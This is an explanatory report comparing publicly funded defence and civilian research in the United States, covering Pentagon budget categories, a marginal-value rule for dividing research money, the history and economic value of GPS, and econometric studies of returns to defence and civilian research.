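# National-security and civilian aims in publicly funded AI and advanced-technology research

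## What defence research money pays for and what the alternatives are

Governments fund research for defence, public health, energy supply and the general advance of knowledge, among other reasons, and in several countries the defence budget is one of the largest sources of that money. The US Department of Defense accounted for half of federal research and development in fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing by the nonpartisan research staff of Congress. The department funds research to keep its forces ahead of possible opponents. Some of the results have also reached civilian life (the internet is the usual example), and supporters of defence research often cite such cases as a second reason to fund it. Critics reply that a government that wants civilian benefits could fund civilian research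 directly.

When the Cold War ended, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment asked in *Defense Conversion* (1993) whether the United States could make good civilian use of the researchers and laboratories that had served military aims. Defence then accounted for 60 per cent of government research and development spending.

### The terms of the argument

Defence research is research and development funded from a defence or security budget, whoever carries it out. It includes a university laboratory's work under an Army grant, but not civilian engine development that a weapons company funds from its own profits.

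American procurement law calls products, services and processes dual-use if they are "capable of meeting requirements for military and nonmilitary applications". This definition is broad enough to include a lorry or a database. MIT's *Dual-Use Readiness Model*, a guide for company founders, argues that the term is more useful as the name of a strategy, a set of choices about which customers to build for, how to test the product and who pays. The difference matters for public programmes too, because under the legal definition an agency can truthfully call a project dual-use even if nobody has looked for a civilian buyer.

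Spin-off is the civilian use of technology first developed for the military, and spin-on is the military use of technology first developed for civilian markets. A paper from the Office of Naval Research, written during the post-Cold War conversion debate, described the older outlook as one-way "technology push" from defence to commerce and argued that technology should flow in both directions. Spin-on has since become more prominent. *U.S. Military Innovation In The 21st Century* uses artificial intelligence and biometrics as case studies of how the military adopts technology from a commercial sector that now leads in innovation.

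A spillover is a benefit from research that goes to people or firms who neither funded nor carried out the research. The term is broader than "spin-off". For example, an engineer who learns a technique on a missile contract and takes it to a medical-device firm creates a spillover, even though no military product has been transferred.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the same money and people. Thirlby, in *Subjective theory of value and accounting cost*, defined cost as "the prospective opportunity displaced by the administrative decision" to take one course and not another. On this view, the cost of a billion-dollar research programme is whatever else the government would have done with the money, which need not be civilian research. In the foreword to the 1993 conversion study, the Office of Technology Assessment called civilian research only one option among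 many for the savings from lower defence research, and named deficit reduction as another. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which the administration reportedly used $8.0 billion of unspent defence research money to pay soldiers when government funding lapsed at the start of fiscal 2026.

### What the Pentagon's research account buys

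The Pentagon's budget for research, development, test and evaluation (RDTE) was $148.1 billion in fiscal 2024. It covers a good deal that few people would call research. The department's *Financial Management Regulation* (2012) divides the account into eight budget activities, numbered roughly in the order a weapon moves from idea to service. The amounts below come from *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026), published by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the statistical office of the US National Science Foundation.

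| Budget activity | What it pays for | Fiscal 2024, $ billion | Share of account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | Study of fundamentals with no product in mind | 2.6 | 1.8% |
| 2. Applied research | Investigation directed at a practical need | 7.6 | 5.1% |
| 3. Advanced technology development | Components and early demonstrators | 11.3 | 7.6% |
| 4. Advanced component development and prototypes | Prototypes, tried in realistic conditions | 39.7 | 26.8% |
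| 5. System development and demonstration | Engineering of a chosen system before production | 26.2 | 17.7% |
| 6. Management support | Test ranges, facilities, running costs | 9.3 | 6.3% |
| 7. Operational system development | Upgrades to systems in service or cleared for full production | 50.6 | 34.1% |
| 8. Software pilot programmes | Development, purchase and upkeep of software | 0.9 | 0.6% |
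| Total | | 148.1 | 100% |

The regulation, as reproduced in MITRE's *Budget Activity Codes*, describes basic research as systematic study without specific processes or products in mind. In an example from NCSES, this includes a study of how plant genomes change but not work to optimise the genome of one particular crop. Applied research is also original investigation, but with a practical aim.

Activities 1 to 3 make up what the Pentagon calls its science and technology budget, which came to $21.5 billion in 2024, or about 15 per cent of the account. The Congressional Research Service describes this portion as the pool of knowledge for future military systems. Activities 4, 5 and 7 apply existing knowledge to current or near-term military needs. A new radar for an aircraft already in service would typically fall under activity 7, the largest of the eight. The Pentagon introduced activity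 8, the newest, in the fiscal 2021 budget after an advisory panel, the Defense Innovation Board, recommended changes in how the department acquires software, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *New DoD RDT&E Appropriation Budget Activity*. Its money can be spent on off-the-shelf commercial software.

For this reason, official statistics leave out part of the account. In 2016 the White House Office of Management and Budget narrowed its definition of development to "experimental" development, meaning work that still adds to knowledge. The definition no longer covers factory tooling or trials meant to confirm that a finished system suits a particular user. This excludes activities 7 and 8, which make up $51.4 billion of the $148.1 billion total. NCSES counts the remaining $96.7 billion as research and development, and more than three-quarters of that is still for activities 4 to 6.

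Depending on the definition, the Pentagon spends $148.1 billion, $96.7 billion, $10.2 billion (basic and applied research together) or $2.6 billion (basic research alone) on research. The choice affects the argument about civilian benefits, because the same list of spin-offs looks thin beside $148.1 billion and impressive beside $10.2 billion. It also matters which part of the department produced the spin-offs. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which admirers of military research cite most often, received $4.4 billion in 2024, about half as much as the Missile Defense Agency and about 4 per cent of the national-defence research total.

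### How the federal government divides its research money

That total includes $6.7 billion of Energy Department work on nuclear weapons, naval reactors and related matters, because federal accounts sort spending by purpose, or "budget function". The next table compares the national-defence function with the main civilian functions, again using NCSES figures. The amounts include research facilities and major equipment, and the last column shows how much of the 2024 money went to basic research.

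| Budget function, $ billion | 2024 actual | 2025 preliminary | 2026 proposed | Basic research, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National defence | 105.7 | 96.7 | 93.4 | 2.8 |
| Health | 47.2 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 22.7 |
| General science | 15.7 | 14.6 | 10.1 | 12.1 |
| Space | 10.2 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Energy | 6.1 | 6.0 | 2.0 | under 0.1 |
| All other | 14.4 | 14.0 | 11.3 | 2.9 |
| Total | 199.3 | 188.6 | 153.7 | 44.9 |

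Defence received 53.0 per cent of the total in 2024 and would have received 60.8 per cent under the president's proposal for 2026. The proposal would have cut defence funding by 3.4 per cent from the 2025 level, but defence's share would have risen because funding for the civilian functions together would have fallen by about a third. These figures do not show a proposal to move civilian research money into defence research.

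The last column may matter more for judging alternatives. Defence supplied over half of all federal research and development money in 2024 but only 6 per cent of the money for basic research. About 45 per cent of civilian research and development money went to basic research, compared with less than 3 per cent of defence money. Moving an average dollar from defence to civilian research would therefore change both the purpose of the work and its stage. If the civilian dollar yielded more, part of the gain might come from funding earlier-stage research, and the Pentagon could have had that part by spending more on basic research (activity 1).

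Defence and civilian research also overlap more than the table suggests. NCSES assigns each activity to only one function, and it counts nearly everything the Defense Department sponsors as national defence, including work with a secondary aim in health or space. Congress gave the department's health programme $2.5 billion for research in fiscal 2026, and trauma care research funded with that money is counted as defence research.

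Published totals for 2026 differ, mainly because only some include supplemental money, which Congress grants outside the annual spending bills. In July 2025 Congress passed a budget law with $156.2 billion for defence, to be spent over several years, and the Pentagon's request assigned about $37 billion of this to research, development, test and evaluation. NCSES leaves that $37 billion out. The Congressional Research Service, using Office of Management and Budget data, includes it and puts the 2026 request at $181.4 billion, with $112.9 billion for the Defense Department. On that count the department's research money would have risen by 23 per cent from 2025, but without the supplement it would have fallen by 18 per cent. Even without the supplement, the two sources differ by about $12 billion on the Defense Department. Agencies report their research inconsistently, and the budget office's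 figures do not always match the agencies' own documents.

The 60.8 per cent defence share is what the administration proposed, and the actual share for 2026 is probably closer to that of earlier years unless one counts the supplemental defence money. In the annual bills for 2026, Congress gave the Pentagon $148.6 billion for research, development, test and evaluation, 3 per cent more than in 2025. It rejected most of the proposed civilian cuts, giving the National Institutes of Health 1 per cent more than the year before and the National Science Foundation 3 per cent less.

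### Three questions that people run together

People who argue about this spending often mix up three questions: whether defence research produces civilian benefits, whether civilian research would produce more, and whether the security that defence research provides is worth the difference.

Defence research has produced some civilian benefits, but it is harder to say how common they are. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017) examined patents filed by organisations that serve defence customers. After controlling for other known influences on diffusion, it found no statistically significant difference between the rates at which military and civilian technologies spread. This challenges the view, held by many scholars, that secrecy and the unusual demands of military customers keep defence technology from spreading. However, the evidence is limited because patents leave out whatever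 the military keeps secret, and the spread of a patented idea does not measure its economic value. The comparison also ignores how many patents each kind of spending produces. If a billion dollars of aircraft upgrades produces fewer patents than a billion dollars of laboratory work, the upgrades lead to less diffusion per dollar even when individual patents spread at the same rate.

Judging whether civilian research would do more than defence research requires knowing what the same engineers would have produced with a civilian brief, and whether firms would have developed the technology anyway a few years later. Neither can be learned from a list of military inventions in civilian use. Economists have estimated the returns to both kinds of spending, and those estimates bear on the question far more directly than the histories do.

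Civilian research probably yields more for civilian life than defence research does, since that is its purpose. No conclusion about the budget follows from this yet, because the defence programme was meant to produce security and the comparison has so far given security a value of zero. Someone who thinks a missile-warning system is necessary can accept that its civilian benefits are negligible and still support it. A spin-off should not win over someone who thinks a weapon is useless, unless the spin-off alone was worth the price. Weighing security against civilian gains requires military judgement about threats and political judgement about how much safety a country wants to buy, and studies of patents or productivity provide neither.

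### A rule for dividing the money

Economics has a standard answer to problems of this kind. *Some Principles of Practical Welfare Economics*, an article on how non-profit institutions should divide their resources, puts it in a few words: "allocate so that the marginal utility is equal in all uses". Marginal utility is the benefit from the last dollar spent. For research with two aims, write S for the security value of that last dollar and V for its civilian value, with a subscript D for defence research and C for civilian research. The money is well divided when

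S_D + V_D = S_C + V_C

The last dollar spent on defence research should be worth as much as the last dollar spent on civilian research, counting both the security and the civilian benefits of each. If one is worth more, money should move towards that kind of research. As money moves, the side that gains it can be expected to use up its best projects and the side that loses it to drop its worst, until the two values are equal.

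Each side of the equation has two terms, and debates often leave out one of them. Advocates of civilian research can forget V_D, the spillover, and advocates of defence research can forget S_C, which includes every spin-on. A spin-on occurs, for example, when an army adopts artificial intelligence that firms built for commercial customers.

Suppose, for illustration, that the last dollar of civilian research yields $1.50 in civilian benefits, and the last dollar of defence research yields $0.40 in civilian spillovers. The defence dollar then yields $1.10 less in civilian benefits, so it is justified only if it yields at least $1.10 more in security. If the civilian dollar contributes $0.20 to security, the defence dollar must contribute at least $1.30. If better evidence showed that the spillover was actually $0.90, the required security advantage would fall to $0.60. It would reach zero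 only if defence research yielded as much civilian benefit as civilian research.

The numbers refer to the last dollar spent, so a famous success, possibly decades old, is little evidence of what the next billion would buy. Recent budgets give some idea of where that billion would go. Between 2025 and the 2026 proposal, Pentagon funding for basic research fell by 16.2 per cent, while funding for operational system development rose by 4.8 per cent. An estimate of V_D based on past university computing grants would be a poor guide to a change of that kind.

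Applying the rule is "more easily said than done", according to the article that states it. Key (1940), in *The Lack of a Budgetary Theory*, had already found American writing on budgets "singularly arid" on how to divide spending among purposes for the greatest return. Security has no market price, so S_D cannot be estimated from data in the way that V_C might be. The rule is perhaps most useful when worked backwards, as in the example, by estimating the civilian terms, calculating how much the extra security would have to be worth, and asking whether the officials responsible would defend that figure. In practice, nobody has the job of asking this. Each agency draws up its own research budget, and Congress funds the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation through separate bills. Those who set defence science budgets more often use a rule of thumb. Defence experts have recommended spending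 3 per cent of the Pentagon's overall budget on science and technology, against an actual 2.5 per cent in 2025, but a fixed percentage is unrelated to what the last dollar achieves.

The rule also assumes that resources can be moved from defence to civilian research. Money can be, within political limits, but researchers and laboratories are harder to move. In 1993 the three American nuclear weapons laboratories employed more than 24,000 people on $3.4 billion a year, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought that civilian projects such as cleaner cars could use some of the defence sector's scientists and engineers, though the match would be imperfect. A transferred dollar buys less at first when the people are more specialised, and a sudden shift costs more than a slow one. If the money would otherwise reduce the deficit or raise soldiers' pay, the right-hand side of the equation should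 be the value of that use instead.

The last dollar spent on a programme with both aims must also produce at least as much combined security and civilian benefit as it would in the better of the two specialised programmes. It can easily do so where the same work serves both security and civilian users, since the government then pays once for a result it would otherwise have bought twice. Where their needs differ, for example if one group needs a ruggedised, secret version and the other a cheap, open one, the programme may produce less of each benefit than a programme specialising in that benefit would.

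## The Global Positioning System

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a constellation of American military satellites whose signals anyone can use to find their position and the exact time. Supporters of defence research often cite it, and it favours their argument because soldiers and civilians need much the same service.

### How the system works and what it cost

Each satellite continuously broadcasts its own position and the time at which the signal left. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three such distances would fix a position in three dimensions if the receiver's clock were perfect. Since it is not, the receiver treats its own clock error as a fourth unknown and uses a fourth satellite to solve for it:

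R_i = d_i(x, y, z) + c·b, for satellites i = 1 to 4

Here R_i is the measured distance to satellite i, d_i is the true distance from the receiver's position (x, y, z), c is the speed of light and b is the error in the receiver's clock. Four measurements give four equations, which a phone with a cheap clock can solve. The satellites' clocks must be far more accurate, because an error of a millionth of a second would put the measured distance off by about 300 metres, the distance light travels in that time. Each satellite therefore carries four atomic clocks, which keep time by the natural frequency of atoms such as caesium, and ground stations check and correct them.

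*Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019) traces GPS to three earlier military projects. The Navy's Transit satellites gave missile submarines their latitude and longitude, but not altitude, which aircraft also need. An Air Force project worked on positioning in three dimensions, and a second Navy project, Timation, put high-stability clocks into orbit. The Pentagon merged these projects in 1973, launched the first GPS satellites in 1978 and had the full system running by 1995. American troops had already used GPS in the 1991 Gulf War to find their way across featureless desert.

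Developing and deploying GPS cost over $10 billion across two decades, according to *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study by the research organisation RAND for the White House. Congress provided more than $2 billion for the core programme in fiscal 2022. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested only $731 million, partly because it planned to spend much less on new satellites. Of that request, $545 million was for research and development. The Transportation Department requested another $100 million, nearly all of it for a system that corrects the signal for aircraft. The fiscal 2022 and 2026 figures come from *Who Pays for GPS?*, a page on the government's GPS website.

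### How civilians gained access

GPS was a dual-use system by design, so "spin-off" describes it poorly. The 1973 memo that set up the programme told its designers to consider civilian needs, and the Pentagon announced a policy of civilian access in 1981. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, and two weeks later the White House offered GPS to civilian aircraft once the system was ready. Many histories credit President Reagan with opening GPS to civilians, but Weeden (2025), an analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government, found no evidence that the offer changed the programme. Reagan's statement still had political effects, because officials cited it for years afterwards when civilian and military agencies disagreed.

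They disagreed most about accuracy. In tests during the 1970s, cheap receivers using the civilian signal determined their position to within 20 to 30 metres, although engineers had expected 100 metres at best. The military worried that enemies would use such an accurate signal, so it adopted a policy called selective availability. As Pace and colleagues explain, the policy added errors to the satellites' clocks and to the orbital data they broadcast.

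Civilian users soon found a way to correct for selective availability, the error deliberately added to the civilian signal. A receiver at a precisely surveyed spot can compare its true position with the position GPS gives, work out the errors and send corrections to other receivers nearby. This method, called differential GPS, was accurate to between 1 and 5 metres. By the mid-1990s the Transportation Department was developing a nationwide version for aircraft, so the government was paying one department to remove an error that another had added. In 1996 the Clinton administration promised to end selective availability within ten years, while the Pentagon developed other ways to deny the signal to an enemy. The Pentagon switched selective availability off in May 2000, well before the deadline.

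The 1996 policy also created a board, jointly chaired by the Defense and Transportation departments, to give civilian users a say in how the system was run. President George W. Bush replaced the board in 2004 with a more senior committee under the same two departments. Although the departments share the chair, they have never split the funding equally. Civilian agencies complained that the Pentagon kept control of the budget and moved slowly on decisions it disliked, while some defence officials saw civilians as "free riders" and wanted to charge them. Successive administrations rejected fees, largely because they would have encouraged other countries to build rival systems. The Space Force still manages the satellites and ground stations. *AFLCMC Takes Full Ownership of Military GPS Programs From Space Force* (Jamison, 2026) reported that the Air Force took over the programmes for military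 receivers in July 2026.

Military control has continued to disadvantage civilian users since 2000. Weeden argues that the Pentagon had a reason not to strengthen civilian signals against jamming by others, because it wanted to be able to jam them itself in wartime. By 2024, false GPS signals were affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly in or near war zones. In 2014, some satellites began testing a civilian signal for safety-critical uses such as aviation, but the signal was still not fully operational in 2025.

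### Estimates of the civilian benefit

The best-known estimate of GPS's economic benefits comes from a 2019 study by O'Connor and colleagues at the research institute RTI International for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the civilian agency for measurement standards. They estimated that GPS brought the American private sector $1.35 trillion in benefits between 1984 and 2017, in 2017 dollars. They did not count benefits to national defence or to users abroad.

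The team interviewed nearly 200 experts, surveyed land surveyors and smartphone users, and asked what each industry would have used without GPS. The usual answer was Loran-C, a network of ground-based radio transmitters originally developed for shipping. Where Loran-C would have been good enough, the team counted no benefit from GPS. Elsewhere, it measured the benefit as lower costs, higher output or what customers would pay for the improved service.

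| Sector | Main source of benefit | 1984–2017, $ billion | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | Faster, more reliable wireless networks | 686.0 | 50.6% |
| Telematics | Better dispatch and routing of vehicles | 325.2 | 24.0% |
| Location-based services | Smartphone apps and consumer devices | 215.7 | 15.9% |
| Surveying | Higher productivity | 48.1 | 3.6% |
| Oil and gas | Positioning for offshore drilling and exploration | 45.9 | 3.4% |
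| Electricity | Reliability and efficiency of the grid | 15.7 | 1.2% |
| Mining | Efficiency and accuracy | 12.4 | 0.9% |
| Agriculture | Precision farming | 5.8 | 0.4% |
| Maritime | Navigation, ports, fishing and boating | Negligible | – |
| Total | | 1,354.8 | 100% |

O'Connor and colleagues advise readers to treat the total as a rough order of magnitude and give a range of $903 billion to $1.8 trillion, which is the central figure plus or minus a third. The real uncertainty is larger, because half the total depends on the assumption that without GPS there would have been no fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. That half, $686 billion, is what consumers would have paid for the extra speed. When the team instead used the prices that phone companies paid for radio spectrum, it got $81 billion, which it treats as a lower bound. Using that figure reduces the total to about $750 billion,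 below the bottom of the published range.

The assumption about 4G is open to doubt. The government spent years testing an improved version of Loran that would have kept time to within 10 to 50 billionths of a second, far more precise than the roughly one to ten millionths required by the 4G standards listed in the study. The team left this system out of its comparison because governments had usually paid for such infrastructure to meet a defence need, and it saw no strong evidence that the upgrade would have gone ahead without one. If a civilian agency would have paid for it, GPS deserves much less credit. An earlier study by the consultant Irv Leveson, which O’Connor and colleagues review, estimated that maintaining an alternative timing source for telecommunications would cost only about $44 million a year.

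Leveson's estimate for the whole economy was $68.7 billion for 2013 alone, within a range of $37.1 billion to $74.5 billion, and Inside GNSS reported that he considered it conservative. The most recent publication, *The Economic Benefits of Global Positioning Systems (GPS)* (O'Connor, 2025), repeats the RTI analysis without extending it past 2017. About 90 per cent of the benefits in that analysis came after 2010, so the total to date is probably much higher.

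Officials often quote another estimate from the RTI study, that losing GPS would cost the American economy $1 billion a day. Goward (2022), in *The billon-dollar-a-day GPS mistake?*, considers this too low because it is less than 1.7 per cent of daily output. Any such estimate measures how much the economy now depends on GPS rather than how much GPS has added. For example, mariners gained almost nothing from GPS compared with Loran-C, but the government later switched Loran-C off, so a long GPS failure would now seriously harm ports and recreational boating.

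### Civilian clocks and military failures

These benefits came partly from civilian research. The National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency that later became NIST, built the first atomic clock in 1949. In 1955, Britain's National Physical Laboratory built the first one accurate enough to serve as a time standard. The US Office of Naval Research also paid for some of the Bureau's early work on caesium and hired a company to produce a military clock. Private firms then made clocks that could survive in space, and the first went into orbit in 1974.

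In the notation of the previous section, the civilian work on clocks belongs under S_C, the security value of civilian research. Crediting GPS entirely to the defence budget omits this term and understates how useful civilian research was to the military. The exchange continued when NIST later used DARPA money to develop an atomic clock the size of a microchip, which private companies now sell for military and commercial use.

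GPS has also had expensive failures. In 2010 the Air Force hired Raytheon to develop a new ground control system for the satellites. The Pentagon cancelled it in April 2026, after spending about $6.27 billion, because tests had found problems that could have put existing military and civilian services at risk, according to U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026). The military has been slow to equip its own forces with secure GPS receivers. Congress's auditors found that full deployment would not come until 2049 or later, according to SatNews' *GAO Report Finds Full Deployment of Secure Military GPS Receivers Delayed* (2026).

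Even without these setbacks, GPS would be weak evidence about defence research in general, because people picked it as an example after it had succeeded. A fair test would count everything the Pentagon funded over the same period, including forgotten projects. Leaving out the successes would be just as misleading, since a few very large ones may account for most of the return on research.

The $1.35 trillion estimate equals roughly nine years of the Pentagon's research account at its 2024 level, and the lower estimate of $750 billion equals about five. The benefits built up over 34 years. The account was smaller for much of that time, but the Pentagon would still have needed more than one success of this size for civilian benefits alone to cover its research spending. ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, may have been another.

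### Whether anyone else would have built it

Defenders of military research have a good reply to much of this, which is that a private company would have had little commercial reason to build GPS. A receiver needs four satellites in view, so reliable worldwide service took a constellation of 24, and a company that could afford only six would have had little to sell. The owner would also have had to encrypt the signal to make anyone pay for it. Most of the measured benefits came more than 37 years after the programme began, and an investor who wanted a 7 per cent annual return would have valued a dollar of benefit in 2010 at about 8 cents in 1973. Even in early 1996, with the constellation complete, RAND was forecasting an American GPS industry of only $9 billion by the end of the decade, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says*.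 The Pentagon did not need a civilian market because it wanted the system for its own forces.

One American company, Geostar, provided satellite positioning and communications from 1983 until 1991. Its closure fits the view that the private market was not ready, although the promise of a free government signal may also have made it harder for Geostar to attract investors and customers.

The reply is much weaker against a civilian government programme, which would not have needed a profit either. The Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration jointly paid to extend Loran-C across the continental United States, finishing in 1990. Without GPS, the most likely civilian system was probably an improved Loran, which would have been less accurate and limited to the areas its transmitters covered, but good enough for many users. The European Union later built a full satellite system, Galileo,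 that defence ministries did not control. Weeden notes that when the Pentagon asked European defence ministers in 2001 to have Galileo's signals changed, they could not do so because they were outside the decision-making process. But Galileo began in 1999 and entered early operation only in 2016. By then GPS had proved the technology and created a market for receivers, and Europe's wish for independence from an American system was one of the reasons for the project. Galileo shows that a civilian body can build such a constellation, but it is poor evidence that one would have built the first.

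The Transportation Department never had nearly enough money to pay for GPS, which makes it more likely that the military was the only available buyer in 1973. But Congress decides how much each department gets, so the Transportation Department's small budget cannot justify how Congress divided the money.

The case for having the military be the first customer for a technology, and wait years for results, is strongest for projects like GPS, which are useless until nearly complete, expensive to finish, and valuable to the armed forces whether or not civilians use them. Much research does not fit that description. A civilian agency can fund a university laboratory for a few million dollars and learn something from it even if no other laboratory is funded.

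## Studies comparing the economic returns to defence and civilian research

People cite GPS because it succeeded, so economists who want to count the failures too look at research spending as a whole and test whether productivity rises after a government spends more. They usually measure total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. When a country gets more output from the same workers and machines, better technology is a likely reason.

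Research can take a decade or more to affect output, so studies of its economic returns need long records. Governments also do not change research budgets at random. If a government cuts research spending during a recession and productivity then falls, the recession may have caused the fall. Researchers therefore look for budget changes that were unrelated to the state of the economy.

### American research budgets since 1947

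Fieldhouse and Mertens make the most direct comparison in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025). They collected data on how much Congress appropriated for research at five agencies between 1947 and 2019: the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and NASA. These agencies usually account for about 90 per cent of federal research spending.

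They identified 257 large changes, meaning rises of at least 5 per cent in a year or cuts of at least 2.5 per cent, after inflation. They read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find out why each one happened. They set aside 46 changes that were responses to the economy, such as the extra money for health research in the 2009 stimulus package. The rest had other motives, such as catching up with Soviet missiles or reducing deaths from cancer. The results were similar when they used all 257 changes.

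They then followed productivity for 15 years after each kind of change. They measured each change by its effect on research capital, which is past research spending added up, with older work counting for less as it becomes obsolete. When a civilian budget increase raised the government's total research capital by 1 per cent, productivity barely moved for several years, then rose to about 0.2 per cent above what it would otherwise have been by the end of the period. The gain was clearly distinguishable from chance only after 8 to 15 years. Valuable patents began to increase before productivity did, as one would expect if research caused the gain.

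State and local governments also built more schools, roads and water systems after civilian research budgets rose, and this construction probably produced part of the 0.2 per cent gain in business productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtracted its estimated contribution and were left with 0.11 per cent. From this they calculated that civilian government research returned 140 to 210 per cent a year and accounted for about a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the war.

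The defence results were much less clear. After an increase in defence research funding, productivity was significantly higher between the second and eighth years and then fell back. On the measure where civilian research scored 0.11, the defence estimates ranged from −0.13 to 0.20 depending on the method, and none was statistically significant. Fieldhouse and Mertens call this inconclusive. The estimates are compatible with a loss, no effect or a return higher than that of civilian research, so they do not establish that defence research has no effect on productivity.

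The civilian result also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on the space race. NASA accounted for the largest part of the civilian increases in dollars. Without NASA, the estimate stays at 0.11, but the margin of error widens, and when the model also estimates a separate effect for defence, the civilian effect is no longer distinguishable from zero. Leaving out the late 1950s and early 1960s also weakens the result. Congress increased NASA's civilian budget largely because of rivalry with the Soviet Union, so some of the best evidence for civilian research comes from a programme that might never have received the money without a military opponent.

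### From an elasticity to a return

The figure of 0.11 is an elasticity, the percentage change in output that follows a 1 per cent change in research capital. An elasticity is not a measure of value for money, because adding 1 per cent to a large stock of research costs more than adding 1 per cent to a small one. To find the return on a dollar, one divides the elasticity by the size of the stock relative to the economy:

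return = elasticity ÷ (K / Y)

K is the stock of research capital and Y is annual output. If K is worth 5 per cent of Y, increasing K by 1 per cent costs 0.05 per cent of Y. If that increase raises annual output by 0.05 per cent, the return is 100 per cent a year.

In the United States, the government's civilian research capital averaged 3.9 per cent of GDP after the war, and its defence research capital averaged 2.7 per cent. The elasticity of 0.11 is for the two stocks together. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate an elasticity of about 0.06 for the civilian stock alone. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives a return of 154 per cent, so an extra dollar of civilian research capital adds about $1.54 to output each year. Their own calculation divides 0.11 by a total stock of about 6 per cent of GDP and gives 185 per cent, while a method that estimates the return directly gives 171 per cent. These are all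 gross returns. Research capital loses about 16 per cent of its value a year, so the net returns are about 16 percentage points lower.

There is no reliable estimate of the elasticity for defence. If it were 0.01, a sixth of the civilian figure, the formula would give a return of 0.01 divided by 0.027, or 37 per cent. This is far below the civilian return but about three times the 12.4 per cent that the Congressional Budget Office estimates for public infrastructure.

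An even smaller elasticity would be enough for defence research to pay for itself without any security benefit. The return would have to cover the 16 per cent of its value that the research loses each year, plus the 7 per cent that Fieldhouse and Mertens use for what the money could earn elsewhere. A return of 23 per cent on a stock of 2.7 per cent requires an elasticity of 0.006. Matching the civilian return of 154 per cent would require about 0.04. The estimates for defence are too scattered to distinguish 0.006 from zero, or even to rule out 0.04.

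### The effect on private research

Public research can lead firms to do less research of their own (crowding out) or more (crowding in). Crowding out could happen if defence projects hired engineers whom civilian firms would otherwise have employed. A defence contract could crowd in research by paying for a laboratory that the firm then uses for its own projects, or by producing results that other firms in the industry build on.

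*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019; journal version 2025) found that publicly funded defence research increased private research, an effect called crowding in. The study covers 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years, and French firms from 1980 to 2015. Defence budgets rise and fall with wars, elections and terrorist attacks, and these changes affect industries that depend heavily on defence money, such as aerospace, much more than those that hardly do, such as textiles. The researchers predicted each industry's defence research from the national total and the industry's usual share of it, then checked whether private research rose and fell with the predicted amounts.

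A 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led to 5 to 6 per cent more privately funded research the next year. In American aerospace, the $3.0 billion that the government spent on defence research in 2002 led to about $1.9 billion of private research spending, or 64 cents per dollar. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries. American firms would spend an estimated $85 billion less on research if there were no defence research, but this estimate extrapolates well beyond the budget changes in the data.

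Fieldhouse and Mertens found that for each extra dollar of defence research capital, private research capital was up to 85 cents higher after about five years, but in later years up to 88 cents lower than it would otherwise have been. For civilian research, the increase was at most 20 cents per dollar. If the later fall is real, a study that measures effects one year ahead will record only the gain.

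Productivity is a better test of economic benefit than an increase in private research, because firms have to pay for that research and could have spent the money on something else. Some of the research may also be contractors preparing for the next weapons competition. Moretti and colleagues found a modest gain in productivity. If defence research in an industry rises by an amount equal to 1 per cent of the industry's output, productivity there grows about 0.08 percentage points faster, at 1.06 per cent a year instead of 0.98. Read literally, this means that a dollar of defence research adds about 8 cents a year to the industry's own output, not counting any gains in other industries. The matching estimates for French firms were too imprecise to be much use.

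In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, a review of this literature, Matt Clancy points out that defence research may not account for all of even the modest gain. Countries that spend more on defence research tend to spend more on civilian research at the same time, and Moretti and colleagues did not specifically control for civilian research spending. They do not claim that defence research is the best way to encourage innovation, since they did not compare it with other public research.

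### Wars and short-run spending

Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), in *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, used a much longer record, American data from 1890 to 2015. They started from dates of news about future military spending, such as the outbreak of a war. Each extra dollar of government spending after such news raised GDP by about a dollar at first, and by a total of $1.70 to $2 over 15 years.

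They attribute the long-run gain to research. Military build-ups increased every kind of government spending, but ten years later only public research was still clearly higher. They also looked at jumps in public research itself, including the wartime project to build the atomic bomb and the moon landings. Output rose even more, and for longer, after these jumps. This part of the study does not separate defence from civilian research, so it supports public research in general but does not show which kind did more.

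The results also depend on very large wars. Antolin-Diaz and Surico still found a long-run effect when they left out any two of the three largest episodes (the two world wars and the Korean War), but the effect became small and statistically insignificant when they left out all three. It is hard to know what this implies for an ordinary peacetime increase in the defence research budget.

The Korean War also fits their explanation badly. The long-run effect still appears without the world wars if the Korean War is included, yet they note that this war did not bring a large increase in defence research. Something else about wartime spending may have raised output in that case, such as what manufacturers learned from producing so much so quickly.

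*Directed Innovation Policies and the Supermultiplier*, a 2026 working paper by Ciaffi, Deleidi and Mazzucato for the German institute IMK, gives the most support to the view that military and civilian research have similar economic returns. They used American data from 1947 to 2018 to estimate how much GDP rises for each extra dollar of public research, averaged over eight years. Their basic model gave $5.40 for military research and $11.54 for civilian research. But civilian research spending had fallen for about four years after military research spending rose, which lowered the military figure. When they held other government spending constant, the figures became $10.98 for military research and $11.93 for civilian research, and they concluded that the two have statistically similar effects.

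The averages do not show the gap that opens over time. By the eighth year, with other spending held constant, the civilian figure had reached $22.15 and the military figure $12.71. The estimates also depend heavily on the period studied. The civilian average falls to $3.53 without the 1960s and rises to $47.86 without the years before 1960. The paper reports 68 per cent confidence bands, which are narrower than the usual 95 per cent bands.

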